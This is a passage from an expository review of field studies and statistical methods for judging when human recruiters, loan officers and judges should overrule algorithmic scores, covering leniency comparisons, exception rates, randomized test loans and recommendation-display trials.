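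Li and colleagues then reweighted the interviewed candidates to estimate the results if a model chose from all applicants. The company would hire an estimated 32% of the people the standard model chose and 27% of those the exploring model chose, compared with 10% of those the recruiters actually chose.

These are the study's most striking figures, but they depend on the assumption that recruiters had no useful private information. This assumption is more plausible here than in most lending. Recruiters never met the applicants and generally didn't see cover letters, because the company's software reduced each application to a standard set of fields. They saw some details that the models lacked, such as a university's name instead of its general rank, but adding finer detail to the features didn't make the model more accurate.

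Finally, the researchers used differences in leniency between recruiters, whom the company assigned to applicants at random. They focused on 54 recruiters who each reviewed more than 50 applications. Even after adjusting for the type of job and location, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th percentile. Leniency was unrelated to the applicants' race, sex, education or referral status.

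If recruiters were good at ranking candidates, the people strict recruiters chose to interview should have done better than those lenient recruiters chose, because strict recruiters were more selective. Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between a recruiter's strictness and how well the interviewees did. If anything, the company hired a slightly larger share of the lenient recruiters' interviewees. This supports the assumption behind the reweighting, but the comparison could miss recruiters' private information if strict recruiters were also less skilled.

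They also estimated how marginal candidates fared, meaning those interviewed only because their recruiter was lenient. The table compares candidates in the top and bottom halves of each model's scores. For job offers, they used versions of the models that predict offers.

| Outcome for marginal candidates | Bottom half of scores | Top half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, standard model | 5.6% | 8.5% |
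| Hired, exploring model | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Received an offer, standard model | 11.1% | 18.3% |
| Received an offer, exploring model | 10.8% | 16.8% |

In every row, candidates with better scores did better, so using the scores to settle close calls would probably help. But the differences are uncertain. For the standard model, the gap is 2.9 points in hiring, with a margin of error of roughly 5, and 7.2 points in offers, with a margin of roughly 8. The gains are also far smaller than those estimated by reweighting, partly because the table compares halves of the score range, whereas the reweighting estimates results for a small group of top-ranked candidates.

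The study is fairly good evidence that these recruiters ranked résumés worse than a model could. Like Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail judges, it can't show what happens when people overrule a model, because the recruiters had no recommendation to overrule.

Hiring is also an imperfect measure of an applicant's quality, since it depends on later interviewers who may share the recruiters' prejudices. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired, too few to be conclusive. Among these, the people recruiters would have been most likely to choose were less likely to receive a top rating.

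Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the applicants recruiters chose to interview, 4.2% of those the standard model chose, and 24.3% of those the exploring model chose. If the employer also valued diversity, some disagreements with the standard model could be worthwhile even if they lowered the hiring rate.

### Loan officers at a UK lender

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a British company that lent to people with poor credit. The average first loan was about £290, to be repaid over five and a half months, at an annual interest rate of over 600%. The data cover 254 loan officers and 45,507 first-time applicants who visited a branch between May 2012 and December 2014.

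The setting suits a leniency comparison unusually well. Branches assigned applicants by blind rotation, except that immigrants went to officers with the same background. The officers interviewed each applicant and decided on the spot. They couldn't change the size, price or length of the loan, and the law prohibited them from giving advice, so they had little influence on repayment after the decision. The share of applicants who took out a loan was 36 percentage points higher for the most lenient officers than for the strictest.

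Marginal applicants defaulted on 44.7% of their first loans, compared with 35.0% for all borrowers, so by that measure the stricter officers were turning away worse risks. But marginal applicants brought in an average long-run profit of £334, compared with £267 for all borrowers. Profit here means everything the customer paid minus everything the company lent them, before staff and funding costs. The company earned most of its money when customers topped up their loans or borrowed again, so a customer who defaulted on the first loan could still be profitable.

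The £334 has a margin of error of about £117, so marginal borrowers may have been no more profitable than average. But they were clearly profitable before those costs, which suggests that stricter officers were losing the company money.

The losses were concentrated in certain groups. Marginal applicants born in Britain brought in £197 each, while marginal immigrants brought in £570 more. The gap between average borrowers in the two groups was only £102, because the averages included many people whom any officer would have accepted. Older marginal applicants were £348 more profitable than younger ones, but there was no clear difference between women and men.

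Dobbie and colleagues attribute this pattern to the officers' pay. Bonuses rose with the number of loans an officer made and fell with defaults in the first few months, but didn't depend on long-run profit. Default rates among marginal immigrants and marginal British-born applicants were similar, as one would expect if officers were trying to avoid early defaults. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than others who would be equally profitable in the long run, so the bonus scheme encouraged officers to reject too many of them.

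The study also used contraction to compare the officers with several scoring rules. It started with the borrowers accepted by the most lenient fifth of officers and estimated what would happen if the rejection rate rose by 8.5 points. The first row of the table shows the results of the next most lenient fifth of officers at that higher rate.

| Who or what chose the extra rejections | Change in default rate | Change in profit per applicant |
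|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| The company's credit score | −0.5 points | +£9 |
| Machine learning model | −4.8 points | +£38 |
| The same model without nationality, age or sex | −3.9 points | +£33 |

The machine learning results come from separate predictions of default and profit. Officers reduced defaults much more than the credit score did, but they also lowered profits, while the score would have raised them slightly. Whether the officers' judgment improved on the score therefore depends on which outcome the company cares about. The score was a weak benchmark, probably because the company had bought one designed for the whole credit market. As always with contraction, the most lenient officers' rejections also improved the score's results somewhat.

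The company set a minimum credit score, and these officers had complete discretion over applicants above it. They saw the score but received no advice to accept or reject, so they weren't overruling a model's recommendation on each applicant. The study contains no lenient overrides, because nobody could approve an applicant below the minimum.

Rejections above the minimum score are closer to harsh overrides. If we treat the minimum as a simple model that recommends accepting everyone who meets it, every rejection in the study goes against that recommendation. The results then suggest that the extra rejections by stricter officers prevented many defaults but lost the company money. They don't show whether the company should have accepted the applicants every officer would have rejected.

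This interpretation relies on monotonicity, and the study found some evidence for it. Officers who were lenient towards one group tended to be lenient towards others. Officers at different levels of leniency also came fairly close to the machine learning model in reducing defaults, which suggests that they differed more in risk tolerance than in skill.

The margins of error may be too narrow, however. Dobbie and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, first calculated each reviewer's leniency and then used it as a single instrument. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues advise against this method because it can leave some bias and ignores the uncertainty in the leniency estimates.

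Dobbie and colleagues also estimate that the company would earn 21% more per applicant if the machine learning model made every decision. This figure has much weaker support than the results for marginal applicants. To calculate it, they used the model's own predictions for the profits the company would have made on people who never took out a loan. They assumed that those predictions were correct and that the officers had no useful private information.

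## Comparing managers by how often they overrule a hiring test

Comparing lenient reviewers with strict ones works best when a rota gives them similar applicants. Many employers don't assign candidates that way, but any employer that uses a test can see which managers often hire against its advice. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) used these differences between managers to test whether overrides lead to better hires. The study deals with overrides directly, because the managers saw a recommendation for each applicant and could ignore it. The final version, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018, is the best-known field study of overrides in hiring.

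### Fifteen firms and one test

The data come from a company that sells a hiring test. Fifteen of its clients used it to fill the same kind of low-skilled service job, which the researchers can't name but compare to data entry, test grading and call-center work. Applicants answer online questions about their personality, technical skills, reasoning and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm based on how long past employees stayed and other outcomes then rates each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (lowest).

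The firms encouraged their human resources managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whom they preferred. After testing began, 445 managers hired 91,319 people from about 403,000 applicants. In the average pool, they hired 23% of applicants rated green, 18% of those rated yellow and 8% of those rated red.

The main outcome is how long each person stayed in the job. Turnover is expensive for these firms because new employees spend their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days. Among people hired after testing began who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed 122 days on average, yellows 110 and reds 92. The gaps might be wider among all applicants, because managers may have hired only the most promising yellows and reds.

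The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that it increased tenure by about 25%, so managers with the test chose better than managers without it. But this doesn't show whether managers with the test would have chosen even better by following it more closely.

### Counting exceptions

The study counts an exception when a manager hires a yellow while a green goes unhired, or a red while a green or yellow does. Each exception therefore combines a lenient override with a harsh one. Managers with more jobs to fill or fewer greens to choose from will make more exceptions, so the researchers divide the count by the largest number possible in that pool:

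exception rate = [Hy × Ug + Hr × (Ug + Uy)] / maximum possible exceptions

Here Hy and Hr are the numbers of yellows and reds hired, and Ug and Uy are the numbers of greens and yellows not hired.

Suppose 5 greens, 3 yellows and 2 reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires one of each color. Four greens and two yellows go unhired. The yellow hire counts as 4 exceptions and the red hire as 6, for a total of 10. The most exceptions she could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and one yellow, so her exception rate is 10/19, or 53%. If she had hired two greens and a yellow, the rate would have been 3/19, or 16%.

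In the study, a pool is the group of people one manager was considering at one location in one month. The average exception rate was 22%. Managers' average rates had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so some overruled the test far more often than others.

The formula doesn't fully separate a manager's choices from her circumstances. A manager who fills one job by drawing a name at random will almost never make an exception with a pool of 100 greens and 1 yellow, but almost always will with 1 green and 100 yellows. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also adjust for each pool's size, color mix and hiring rate.

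### Information, bias and the slope

Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to interpret the exception rates. A manager values each applicant at

(1 − k) × a + k × b

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts her to the applicant, and k is the weight she gives it. The study calls k bias, but it covers honest mistakes as well as favoritism. The manager knows b but has only an imperfect private signal of a, in addition to the test result.

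Managers with better private information make more exceptions because they can spot good applicants whom the test rated yellow. More biased managers also make more exceptions, but their bias lowers the quality of their hires. If no managers were biased, those who made more exceptions would be better informed and would make better hires, so if they make worse hires, they must be biased or mistaken.

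This doesn't mean a ban on exceptions would help. The table applies the model to three managers who each hire a fifth of their applicants. Half the applicants are green and would stay 120 days on average, and the other half are yellow and would stay 110. Managers A and B have equally good private information about who will stay. B and C have equally strong biases, and C has no private information. The last column shows what would happen if all three managers could hire only green applicants but still choose among them.

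| Manager | Yellows among hires | Average tenure, free choice | Average tenure, greens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: informed, unbiased | 33% | 144 days | 139 days |
| B: informed, biased | 40% | 131 days | 131 days |
| C: uninformed, biased | 38% | 116 days | 120 days |

In a firm that employed only A and B, the manager who made more exceptions would have the worse hires. A ban on exceptions would still shorten the tenure of A's hires by five days and have almost no effect on B's. In a firm with only A and C, the slope would also be negative, but a ban would help C. A negative slope is therefore evidence of bias, but it doesn't show whether the bias outweighs the private information.

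A positive slope wouldn't rule out bias either. B makes more exceptions than C and better hires, although they are equally biased.

### Six percent shorter tenure

The researchers compared managers at the same location, adjusting for month of hire, type of position, local unemployment and the applicant pool. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, tenure was about 6% shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no difference to about 11%. Completed jobs after testing began lasted 116 days on average, so a 6% reduction is roughly a week.

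The size of the result also depends on how one counts exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues got about the same result when they divided the count by the number that random hiring would produce. They also scored managers by giving them two points for each green hire and one for each yellow. Comparing this score with the highest possible score gave a reduction of 7%, but comparing it with the score from random hiring gave a reduction of 1.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

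In a second analysis, Hoffman and colleagues examined whether the test helped less where managers often ignored it. Introducing the test increased tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at one whose rate was a standard deviation higher. This could happen if exceptions wasted useful advice. But, as they acknowledge, managers who were already good at choosing people would also make many exceptions and gain little from a test.

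### Average hires and exceptional hires

The 6% applies to everyone a manager hired, not just the exceptions. Suppose two managers each hire 10 people from similar pools. One hires 8 greens and 2 yellows, who stay 120 days on average. The other hires 5 greens and 5 yellows, who stay 114 days on average. The first group stays 60 days longer in total. If the other seven hires in each group stay equally long, the first manager's three extra greens stay an average of 20 days longer than the second manager's three extra yellows.

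The comparison therefore provides some of the missing outcomes, because one manager hires the kind of green that another passes over. But the second manager may be worse at choosing among greens. If her five greens each stayed 12 days less than the first manager's choices would have, that would account for all 60 days, and her exceptions would have done no harm.

The study's averages give a rough idea of how much the exceptions themselves might matter. In a typical pool of 260 applicants with 48 hires, raising the exception rate by 10 points means replacing about 9 green hires with yellows, or about 6 with reds. If hires of each color stayed as long as the average for that color, tenure would fall by 2% or 3%. The rest of the 6% could be chance, or managers who make many exceptions could also be choosing worse applicants within a color. Hoffman and colleagues found some sign of this among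 reds, but these managers' greens and yellows stayed about as long as other managers' did.

Even if exceptions do harm on average, some may be worth making. A manager might make two excellent exceptions a month and then six poor ones. The slope doesn't separate the excellent exceptions from the poor ones, so the firm can't use it to decide where to set a limit.

### Applicants passed over at first and hired later

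The direct way to judge an exception is to compare the yellow applicant who got the job with the green applicant who didn't. This is usually impossible, but some green applicants whom a manager passed over one month started work in a later month. Hoffman and colleagues compared them with the applicants hired as exceptions before them from the same pool, adjusting for the month each person started.

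The table shows how much longer the passed-over applicants stayed. It also includes an earlier draft's estimates, as reported in NBER's 2016 research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

| Comparison | Earlier draft | Final version | Margin of error, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed-over greens and yellow exceptions | 8% | 4% | ±7 points |
| Passed-over greens and red exceptions | 24% | 14% | ±12 points |
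| Passed-over yellows and red exceptions | 17% | 12% | ±12 points |

The result for yellow exceptions is compatible with no difference, or even with their staying slightly longer than the greens. The evidence that hiring reds first was a mistake is stronger, although the size of the difference is uncertain. All three estimates shrank between the drafts, the first two by nearly half, so they evidently depend on the researchers' choices in the analysis.

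This comparison addresses one weakness of the 6% result. If a month's greens are unusually weak, a manager may be right to hire yellows, even though her hires will leave sooner than the location's usual recruits. Comparing people from the same pool avoids this problem, because a yellow hired for good reason should outlast the greens available at the time.

Most passed-over applicants are still missing from the comparison, however. In the average pool, managers hired only 23% of the greens, and many of the others never worked for the firm. Suppose a manager passes over ten greens who interviewed badly. Nine would have quit within weeks, but the tenth was only nervous, and the firm hires him a month later after a second interview. The comparison includes only the tenth, so the manager appears to have been wrong despite being right about the other nine.

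The comparison could instead understate the cost of passing over greens. The best greens may have found work elsewhere within days, leaving weaker ones for the firm to hire later.

Hoffman and colleagues checked whether people who start late stay in the job for a different length of time. Among people with the same color rating on the test, those who started one, two or three months after applying stayed about as long as those who started in the month they applied. This makes it less likely that the delay explains the results, but the check includes only people who were eventually hired, so it can't show how applicants who were never hired would have done.

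### Job offers the researchers couldn't see

The data show who started work but not who received an offer. If ten green applicants turn down a job and the manager then hires a yellow one, the study counts ten exceptions even though she followed the test's ranking.

Slow offers could produce the negative slope on their own. Suppose one manager takes two weeks to make offers and another takes two days. The slow manager loses her best green applicants to other employers and fills the jobs with yellow ones. Her hires leave sooner, and she appears to overrule the test often, but only because her offers are slow. A cap on exceptions would leave her with unfilled jobs.

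Hoffman and colleagues reply that local unemployment rates partly account for how easily applicants can find other work, and that averaging over a manager's pools (18 for the average manager) smooths out months with unusually many refusals. They also repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as hires, which account for 84% of hires. A manager is less likely to run out of greens in these pools, so we would expect the reduction in tenure to shrink if refusals by greens caused the pattern. Instead, it rose from 6% to 11%.

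This is the strongest of their replies, but it doesn't rule out the problem. With 50 greens and 48 jobs, a manager has to hire a yellow or red once three greens decline. The reply also doesn't help if one manager's offers are consistently slower or less attractive than her colleagues'.

Weak applicant pools cause a similar problem. Averaging evens out occasional bad months, but it doesn't correct for a manager who always recruits for an unpopular shift. Her greens might be less committed than other greens at the same location, and adjusting for the number of greens wouldn't capture that. Because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random, the comparison depends on the assumption that pools that are similar in the data are also similar in other ways.

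It is also unclear who made each decision. At one firm, the human resources manager typically endorsed a candidate and a manager in operations made the final call. Some applicants dealt with several human resources managers, and the researchers assigned each applicant to the manager they had the most contact with. Some of the exceptions recorded for a manager may therefore have been made by someone else.

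### Productivity and other goals

A manager might knowingly accept shorter tenure in exchange for faster work. At the six firms with data on individual output, employees completed an average of 8.4 tasks per hour. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with 0.11 fewer tasks per hour, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.08 tasks per hour, or 1%, so faster work is unlikely to have made up for 6% shorter tenure.

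These data record output for about a quarter of all hires, all of whom completed their training, so outcomes are missing for anyone who quit before then. If managers who make many exceptions also hire more people who drop out of training, their remaining hires will look better than the full group. That would make exceptions look more useful than they are, yet the study found no sign of a benefit.

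Output per hour is a reasonable measure for this job because employees do a single task and work alone, but it doesn't cover everything a manager might care about. An official at the testing company told the researchers that recruiters always have hiring targets, such as having 20 people ready to start on March 1. A yellow applicant who can start immediately may be more useful to the manager, and perhaps to the firm, than a green applicant who needs another month.

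Bias could also mean discrimination, but the study has no data on applicants' race, sex or age. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) examines discrimination using 36,880 applications to jobs for new college graduates across the United States. In its model, discrimination increases with the share of a hiring decision that rests on subjective judgment. If that is right, giving managers more freedom to overrule a test could lead to more discrimination, but the paper's audit measures callbacks, not job performance.

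Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying their results to every job. A manager's impressions may be worth more when the work is complex or involves a team. Managers who supervise the people they hire can also learn from their mistakes, but the managers in this study generally didn't supervise their hires.

### When to limit exceptions

In *Selecting Applicants* (2019; final version in *Econometrica*, 2021), Frankel studies what a firm should do when its managers have both useful information and biases. In his model, the firm fills a fixed number of jobs. It sees applicants' test scores, but only the manager knows her impressions of them, which mix information with bias. The firm can't reward her for good hires, so it can only restrict whom she hires.

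The best restriction is often a minimum average test score for the people a manager hires. She can still hire a low scorer, but she has to offset that choice with higher scorers, so she saves her exceptions for the applicants she likes most. The firm sets the minimum so that the weakest person hired at each score is about equally good. If the weakest low scorers hired are worse than the high scorers they displaced, the minimum is too low.

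In Frankel's main numerical example, the firm hires a third of its applicants. The manager's information is more accurate than the test, but her biases are as large as the real differences in quality between applicants. The table gives quality in standard deviations, and the average applicant scores zero on both measures.

| Rule | Average test score of hires | Average quality of hires |
|---|---|---|
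| Hire the highest scorers | 2.44 | 0.488 |
| Let the manager choose freely | 0.87 | 0.486 |
| Set the best minimum average score | 2.01 | 0.591 |

Banning exceptions and allowing complete freedom are almost equally good, but the minimum score improves on both by about 21%. A firm that compared only those two rules would miss this gain. The best minimum is much closer to the average score under a ban than to the average under free choice, so the manager can make exceptions, but far fewer than she would like.

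The minimum average score should be lower if the manager is better informed and higher if she is more biased. The firm often won't know which she is, and both kinds of manager will want to hire more low scorers. Frankel shows that the firm should then set a minimum that is right on average for the managers it constrains. It won't constrain managers with little private information and little bias, because they will choose to hire people whose average score is above it.

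These results assume that quality, test scores, information and bias are normally distributed. They also assume that among applicants with the same score, the ones the manager prefers are better on average. If the preferred applicants are worse on average, the firm would do better to choose at random among applicants with the same score.

The rule works fairly well even with few applicants. In Frankel's simulations with 4 jobs and 12 applicants, a minimum that adjusts to the scores in the pool achieved 72% of the possible improvement over following the test. With 32 jobs and 96 applicants, it achieved 96%. Fixed quotas for each range of scores achieved only 59% and 85%, because they prevented a manager from hiring more low scorers in a month when several were outstanding.

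A firm with a color-coded test could give 2 points for each green hire, 1 for each yellow and 0 for each red, and require an average of, for example, 1.5. A manager hiring four people could meet that requirement with two greens and two yellows, or with three greens and a red. A red counts as a bigger exception than a yellow under this rule, whereas a cap on the number of exceptions would count them equally. The firm would still have to decide how many points each color deserves.

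Frankel also considers managers who are prejudiced for or against a group that the firm can identify from its records. If the managers have no other biases and the firm knows how well informed they are, it can correct the prejudice by fixing the acceptance rate for each combination of group and test score. But the information may also put a group at a disadvantage. *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) studies the related choice of whether to select applicants oneself or delegate the task when groups are equally good but the available information is noisier or more negative for one of them. A minimum average score could be unfair then, because a manager who recognized that a group's scores were too low would have to use up exceptions to correct them.

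To set the minimum, the firm needs to know how biased and how well informed its managers are. Frankel shows that the firm can work this out from the average test score and average performance of a manager's past hires, if she chose freely and didn't expect the firm to use the results to restrict her later. For a given average test score, better average performance justifies a lower minimum. But the calculation makes up for the missing outcomes only by assuming bell curves and a known relationship between test scores and quality among all applicants. If either assumption were wrong, the same average performance could lead to a different minimum.

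Frankel also suggests the more direct approach of trying different minimums and seeing which leads to the best hires. The firm then needs outcomes only for the people it hires under each minimum. The comparison is fair if the minimums apply to similar managers and applicants, which the firm could arrange by assigning the minimums at random.

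## Accepting applicants at random to see their outcomes

A lender or employer can also accept some of the people it would normally reject and track how they do. If it picks them at random, their results are a fair guide to how the rest of the people it would reject would have done.

### Interviews for candidates whom screeners rejected

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) ran an experiment of this kind at a large company hiring software engineers. Screeners normally read the résumés and chose whom to interview. The company trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict who would get a job offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored around 40,000 new applications and approved about 800, each with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer.

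Half of the 800 candidates the algorithm approved, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. Screeners reviewed the other half as usual, along with everyone the algorithm had not approved. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, so interviewers couldn't treat the algorithm's choices differently.

About 50% of the group that went to the screeners got an interview, compared with about 80% of the automatic group, where the rest had withdrawn, usually to take another job. The extra 30% are people whom the algorithm approved and a screener would have rejected. To estimate how often they passed, Cowgill divides the difference between the groups in the share who passed an interview by the difference in the share who had one, the same kind of ratio as for marginal applicants. Monotonicity is much easier to defend here, because the lottery could give a candidate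 an interview but never took one away.

Thirty-seven percent of the people screeners would have turned away passed their interviews and got an offer. About 87% of those offered a job accepted.

In the study's best-known figures, these candidates were 14% more likely to pass and 18% more likely to accept an offer. The 14% is relative to candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. Cowgill doesn't specify whether it means percentage points, in which case those candidates passed about 23% of the time, or a relative increase, in which case they passed about 32% of the time. The comparison group for the 18% is less clear, and the results section instead gives acceptance as about 15% above the control group's average.

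In terms of the four-cell table, the experiment fills in the harsh overrides, so only the people both rejected remain unseen.

The comparison of harsh overrides with agreed candidates suggests that a screener's approval added nothing to the algorithm's. Testing whether the algorithm chose better than the screeners requires comparing the harsh overrides with the candidates only the screeners chose. Cowgill calls this the relevant baseline for most questions, but the 2020 draft still has "X%" where the result should be. The draft does report that the algorithm's candidates passed more often than the screeners' did when the algorithm was limited to the same number of interviews.

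The samples are also small. With 400 candidates in each half, the lottery produced about 120 extra interviews. A simple version of the calculation gives the 37% a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points, so the advantage over the agreed candidates could be luck. Even at the bottom of that range, one in five of the people screeners rejected would have passed. Only about 40 extra hires support the finding that the algorithm's candidates were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted.

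### What screeners did when they knew the recommendation

The screeners in the control group didn't know what the algorithm had recommended, so their rejections weren't overrides in the usual sense. Cowgill also showed screeners the candidates who had received automatic interviews, told them that the algorithm had suggested the interview, and asked whether they agreed. They agreed for 85% of the candidates who hadn't withdrawn. Screeners who didn't know the recommendation approved 60%.

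Most of the disagreements disappeared once screeners knew what the algorithm had recommended. The remaining 15%, between 40 and 50 people, are much closer to real harsh overrides, and the company interviewed them anyway. This tests overrides unusually directly, because the reviewer gives an opinion on every candidate but that opinion doesn't determine whose outcome the company sees.

Cowgill tested the screeners' judgment using their ratings of these candidates on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings predicted who would pass the interviews, but not once the algorithm's score was taken into account. They didn't predict at all who would accept an offer. This suggests that the screeners had little useful private information, which is plausible since their ratings and the algorithm's score were based on the same résumés. A manager who has met the candidate might do better.

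### The cost of test loans

A lender could do something similar by approving a random quarter of its harsh overrides. In the running example, it would make 15 extra loans for every 1,000 applicants. If 4 of the 15 defaulted, the lender would estimate that 16 of the 60 harsh overrides would have defaulted, which is more than the break-even number of 9. But with so few loans, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 30.

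The table shows how many test loans the lender would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from the lenient overrides, which default at 15%. It assumes that a repaid loan earns $200 and a default costs $1,000.

| True default rate of harsh overrides | Test loans needed | Applicants needed | Profit or loss on the test loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62 | 4,200 | +$8,700 |
| 10% | 383 | 25,500 | +$30,600 |
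| 20% | 602 | 40,200 | −$24,100 |
| 25% | 172 | 11,500 | −$17,200 |
| 33% | 59 | 4,000 | −$11,800 |

The test makes money if the reviewer has been turning down good customers and loses money if she has been right to reject them, though the loss may be worth it. At a true rate of 25%, her overrides earn the lender $7,200 more per 1,000 applicants than following the model would. If the test stopped the lender from banning overrides by mistake, those extra earnings would cover the loss after about 2,400 further applicants.

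Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A lender with 1,000 applicants a month would need almost a year to make the 172 loans, and then up to two more years to see how they turned out. By then the reviewer may have left or the lender may have replaced the model.

The lender should make the random choice after the reviewer decides, and shouldn't tell her which rejections it will reverse. Otherwise she might become careless, or reject more people to make a point. The test loans also need the same terms and collections process as other loans.

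### Lending below the cut-off

The test loans above went to people with good scores. A lender could instead accept some applicants below the cut-off at random, which is more useful for rebuilding a scorecard. For *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman worked with a lender in Manila that expanded by randomly accepting some marginally creditworthy applicants. They studied how credit affected the borrowers and their businesses, but a lender can also use a lottery like this to learn how such applicants repay.

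Loans below the cut-off provide only part of the evidence needed to judge overrides. Suppose the lender makes loans to 50 of the 240 people whom both the reviewer and the model rejected, and 18 of them default (36%). Only 15% of the reviewer's lenient overrides defaulted, so she was good at finding the better risks among people with poor scores. But this doesn't show whether the people she accepted were better risks than those she rejected in the harsh overrides.

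### Deciding when to stop

A fixed sample size can be wasteful if the first few loans go badly. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out how long a lender should keep lending to a group whose repayment rate it doesn't know. In the simplest version, everyone in the group looks the same to the lender. A repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c, so lending is profitable if the repayment rate is above c. With the amounts in the table, c is 5/6, or about 83%.

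Let p̂ be the lender's current estimate of the repayment rate and n the amount of evidence behind it. The value of being in that position is

V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ[p̂ V(n+1, (np̂+1)/(n+1)) + (1−p̂) V(n+1, np̂/(n+1))], 0 }

The term p̂ − c is the expected profit or loss on the next loan. The part in square brackets is the value of carrying on with a slightly higher estimate if the borrower repays or a slightly lower one if they default. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later profits. At γ = 0.99, a profit 100 applicants from now is worth about 37% as much as one today. The zero is the value of stopping. Since rejected applicants provide no information, a lender that stops has no reason to start again.

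The lender should make the loan whenever the first option is worth more than zero. Wei proves that the lender should therefore accept some groups whose estimated repayment rate is below c, because their true rate might be higher. The acceptance threshold is lowest at the start and rises to c as evidence accumulates.

For example, suppose a group's repayment rate is equally likely to be 60% or 90%. The average is 75%, so the lender expects to lose $100 on each loan and would normally reject everyone. But if it makes 20 test loans and continues only if at least 16 are repaid, it loses $2,000 on average during the test and then gains an average of about $31 per later applicant. It recovers the loss after about 65 more applicants. The lender would do better with Wei's rule, under which it reconsiders after every loan.

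If the lender wants to maximize its average undiscounted profit over an endless future, it should never completely stop accepting applicants to see their outcomes, because any finite cost of learning becomes negligible in that average. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to applicants with different features. When there are only a few combinations of features, the lender can run a separate rule for each.

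A lender could treat applicants rejected by harsh overrides as one of these groups and keep approving them until the results showed that the reviewer was right. But the formula assumes that each outcome arrives before the next decision, which is unrealistic for loans that take two years to go bad. A rule designed to maximize profit can also overestimate a group's default rate, because the lender stops approving the group after a run of bad luck and never sees the later repayments that would have corrected the estimate.

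### Records from other lenders

Some rejected applicants get a loan elsewhere, and the lender that rejected them can buy their repayment records from a credit bureau. As Nguyen explains, using these records assumes that default on another product is equivalent to default on the lender's own. It also requires the bureau to have records for a large share of the rejected applicants, and those without records are probably not a random group.

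Suppose the bureau has records of loans to 40 of the 60 people in the harsh overrides, and 8 of the 40 defaulted (20%). If the other 20 people were similar, 12 of the 60 would have defaulted, which would mean the reviewer did better than the model. But the true number could be anywhere from 8 to 28. Some of the 20 may have decided not to borrow, while others may have been refused by every lender they tried. The 40 were also screened by another lender's reviewer, so the selective labels problem remains, though it is milder.

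The loans may also differ. A rejected applicant may pay a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, or borrow a smaller amount, which makes it less likely. As in the earlier credit card example, the lender can use its accepted applicants to check how closely the two kinds of default match.

Bureau records are still attractive because nobody has to make a loan they expect to lose money on. Employers seldom have this option. Cowgill notes that firms typically can't see how other companies evaluated a candidate, and that those evaluations might not be a good guide anyway.

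### Trials that show or hide the recommendation

In other experiments, a person makes every decision, and researchers randomize whether that person sees the model's recommendation. These trials don't reveal any rejected applicant's outcome, but they can still show whether seeing the recommendation improves decisions.

Suppose a lender shows the recommendation for 1,000 applications, chosen at random, and hides it for another 1,000. Count as errors both loans that default and good applicants turned away. If R of each 1,000 applicants would repay a loan, then

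errors = defaults + (R − repaid loans)

R is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract.

| | Loans | Defaults | Repaid | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 680 | 46 | 634 | R − 588 |
| Recommendation shown | 700 | 41 | 659 | R − 618 |

Showing the recommendation prevented 5 bad loans and 25 rejections of good applicants, for a total of 30 errors. The lender can tell only the difference in errors between the two groups, not how many errors each contains. The same method works if one kind of error costs more than the other.

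*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* develops this approach and applies it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release people without a deposit or require cash bail, and saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of cases. The data cover 1,891 cases from the first 12 months. The method assumes that the recommendation affects people's behavior only through the judge's decision, and that seeing it in one case doesn't change the judge's decisions in later ones. An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues of the same trial needed further assumptions because it considered what each person would do under both possible decisions.

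The judge disagreed with the algorithm in 30% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and in 24% when it was shown. Showing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

The algorithm did not decide any cases on its own, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on how many errors it would have made. The bounds were narrow enough to show that it would have made more errors than the judge did, with or without the algorithm's help, in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes.

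This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Angelova and colleagues that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm, because the two studies measure different things. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Much of the algorithm's extra error came from recommending cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. A more lenient cut-off might have reduced those errors, so the result doesn't show that the judge was better at ranking people by risk.

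A trial of this kind also can't measure how much overrides help or hurt. Suppose that seeing the recommendation stops a loan officer from making 50 bad decisions, but she still makes 60 harsh overrides that lose the lender money. The trial would correctly show that the recommendation helps, but the lender might wrongly conclude that her overrides help too. To judge the overrides, the lender needs to know what would have happened if she had followed the recommendation in those cases.

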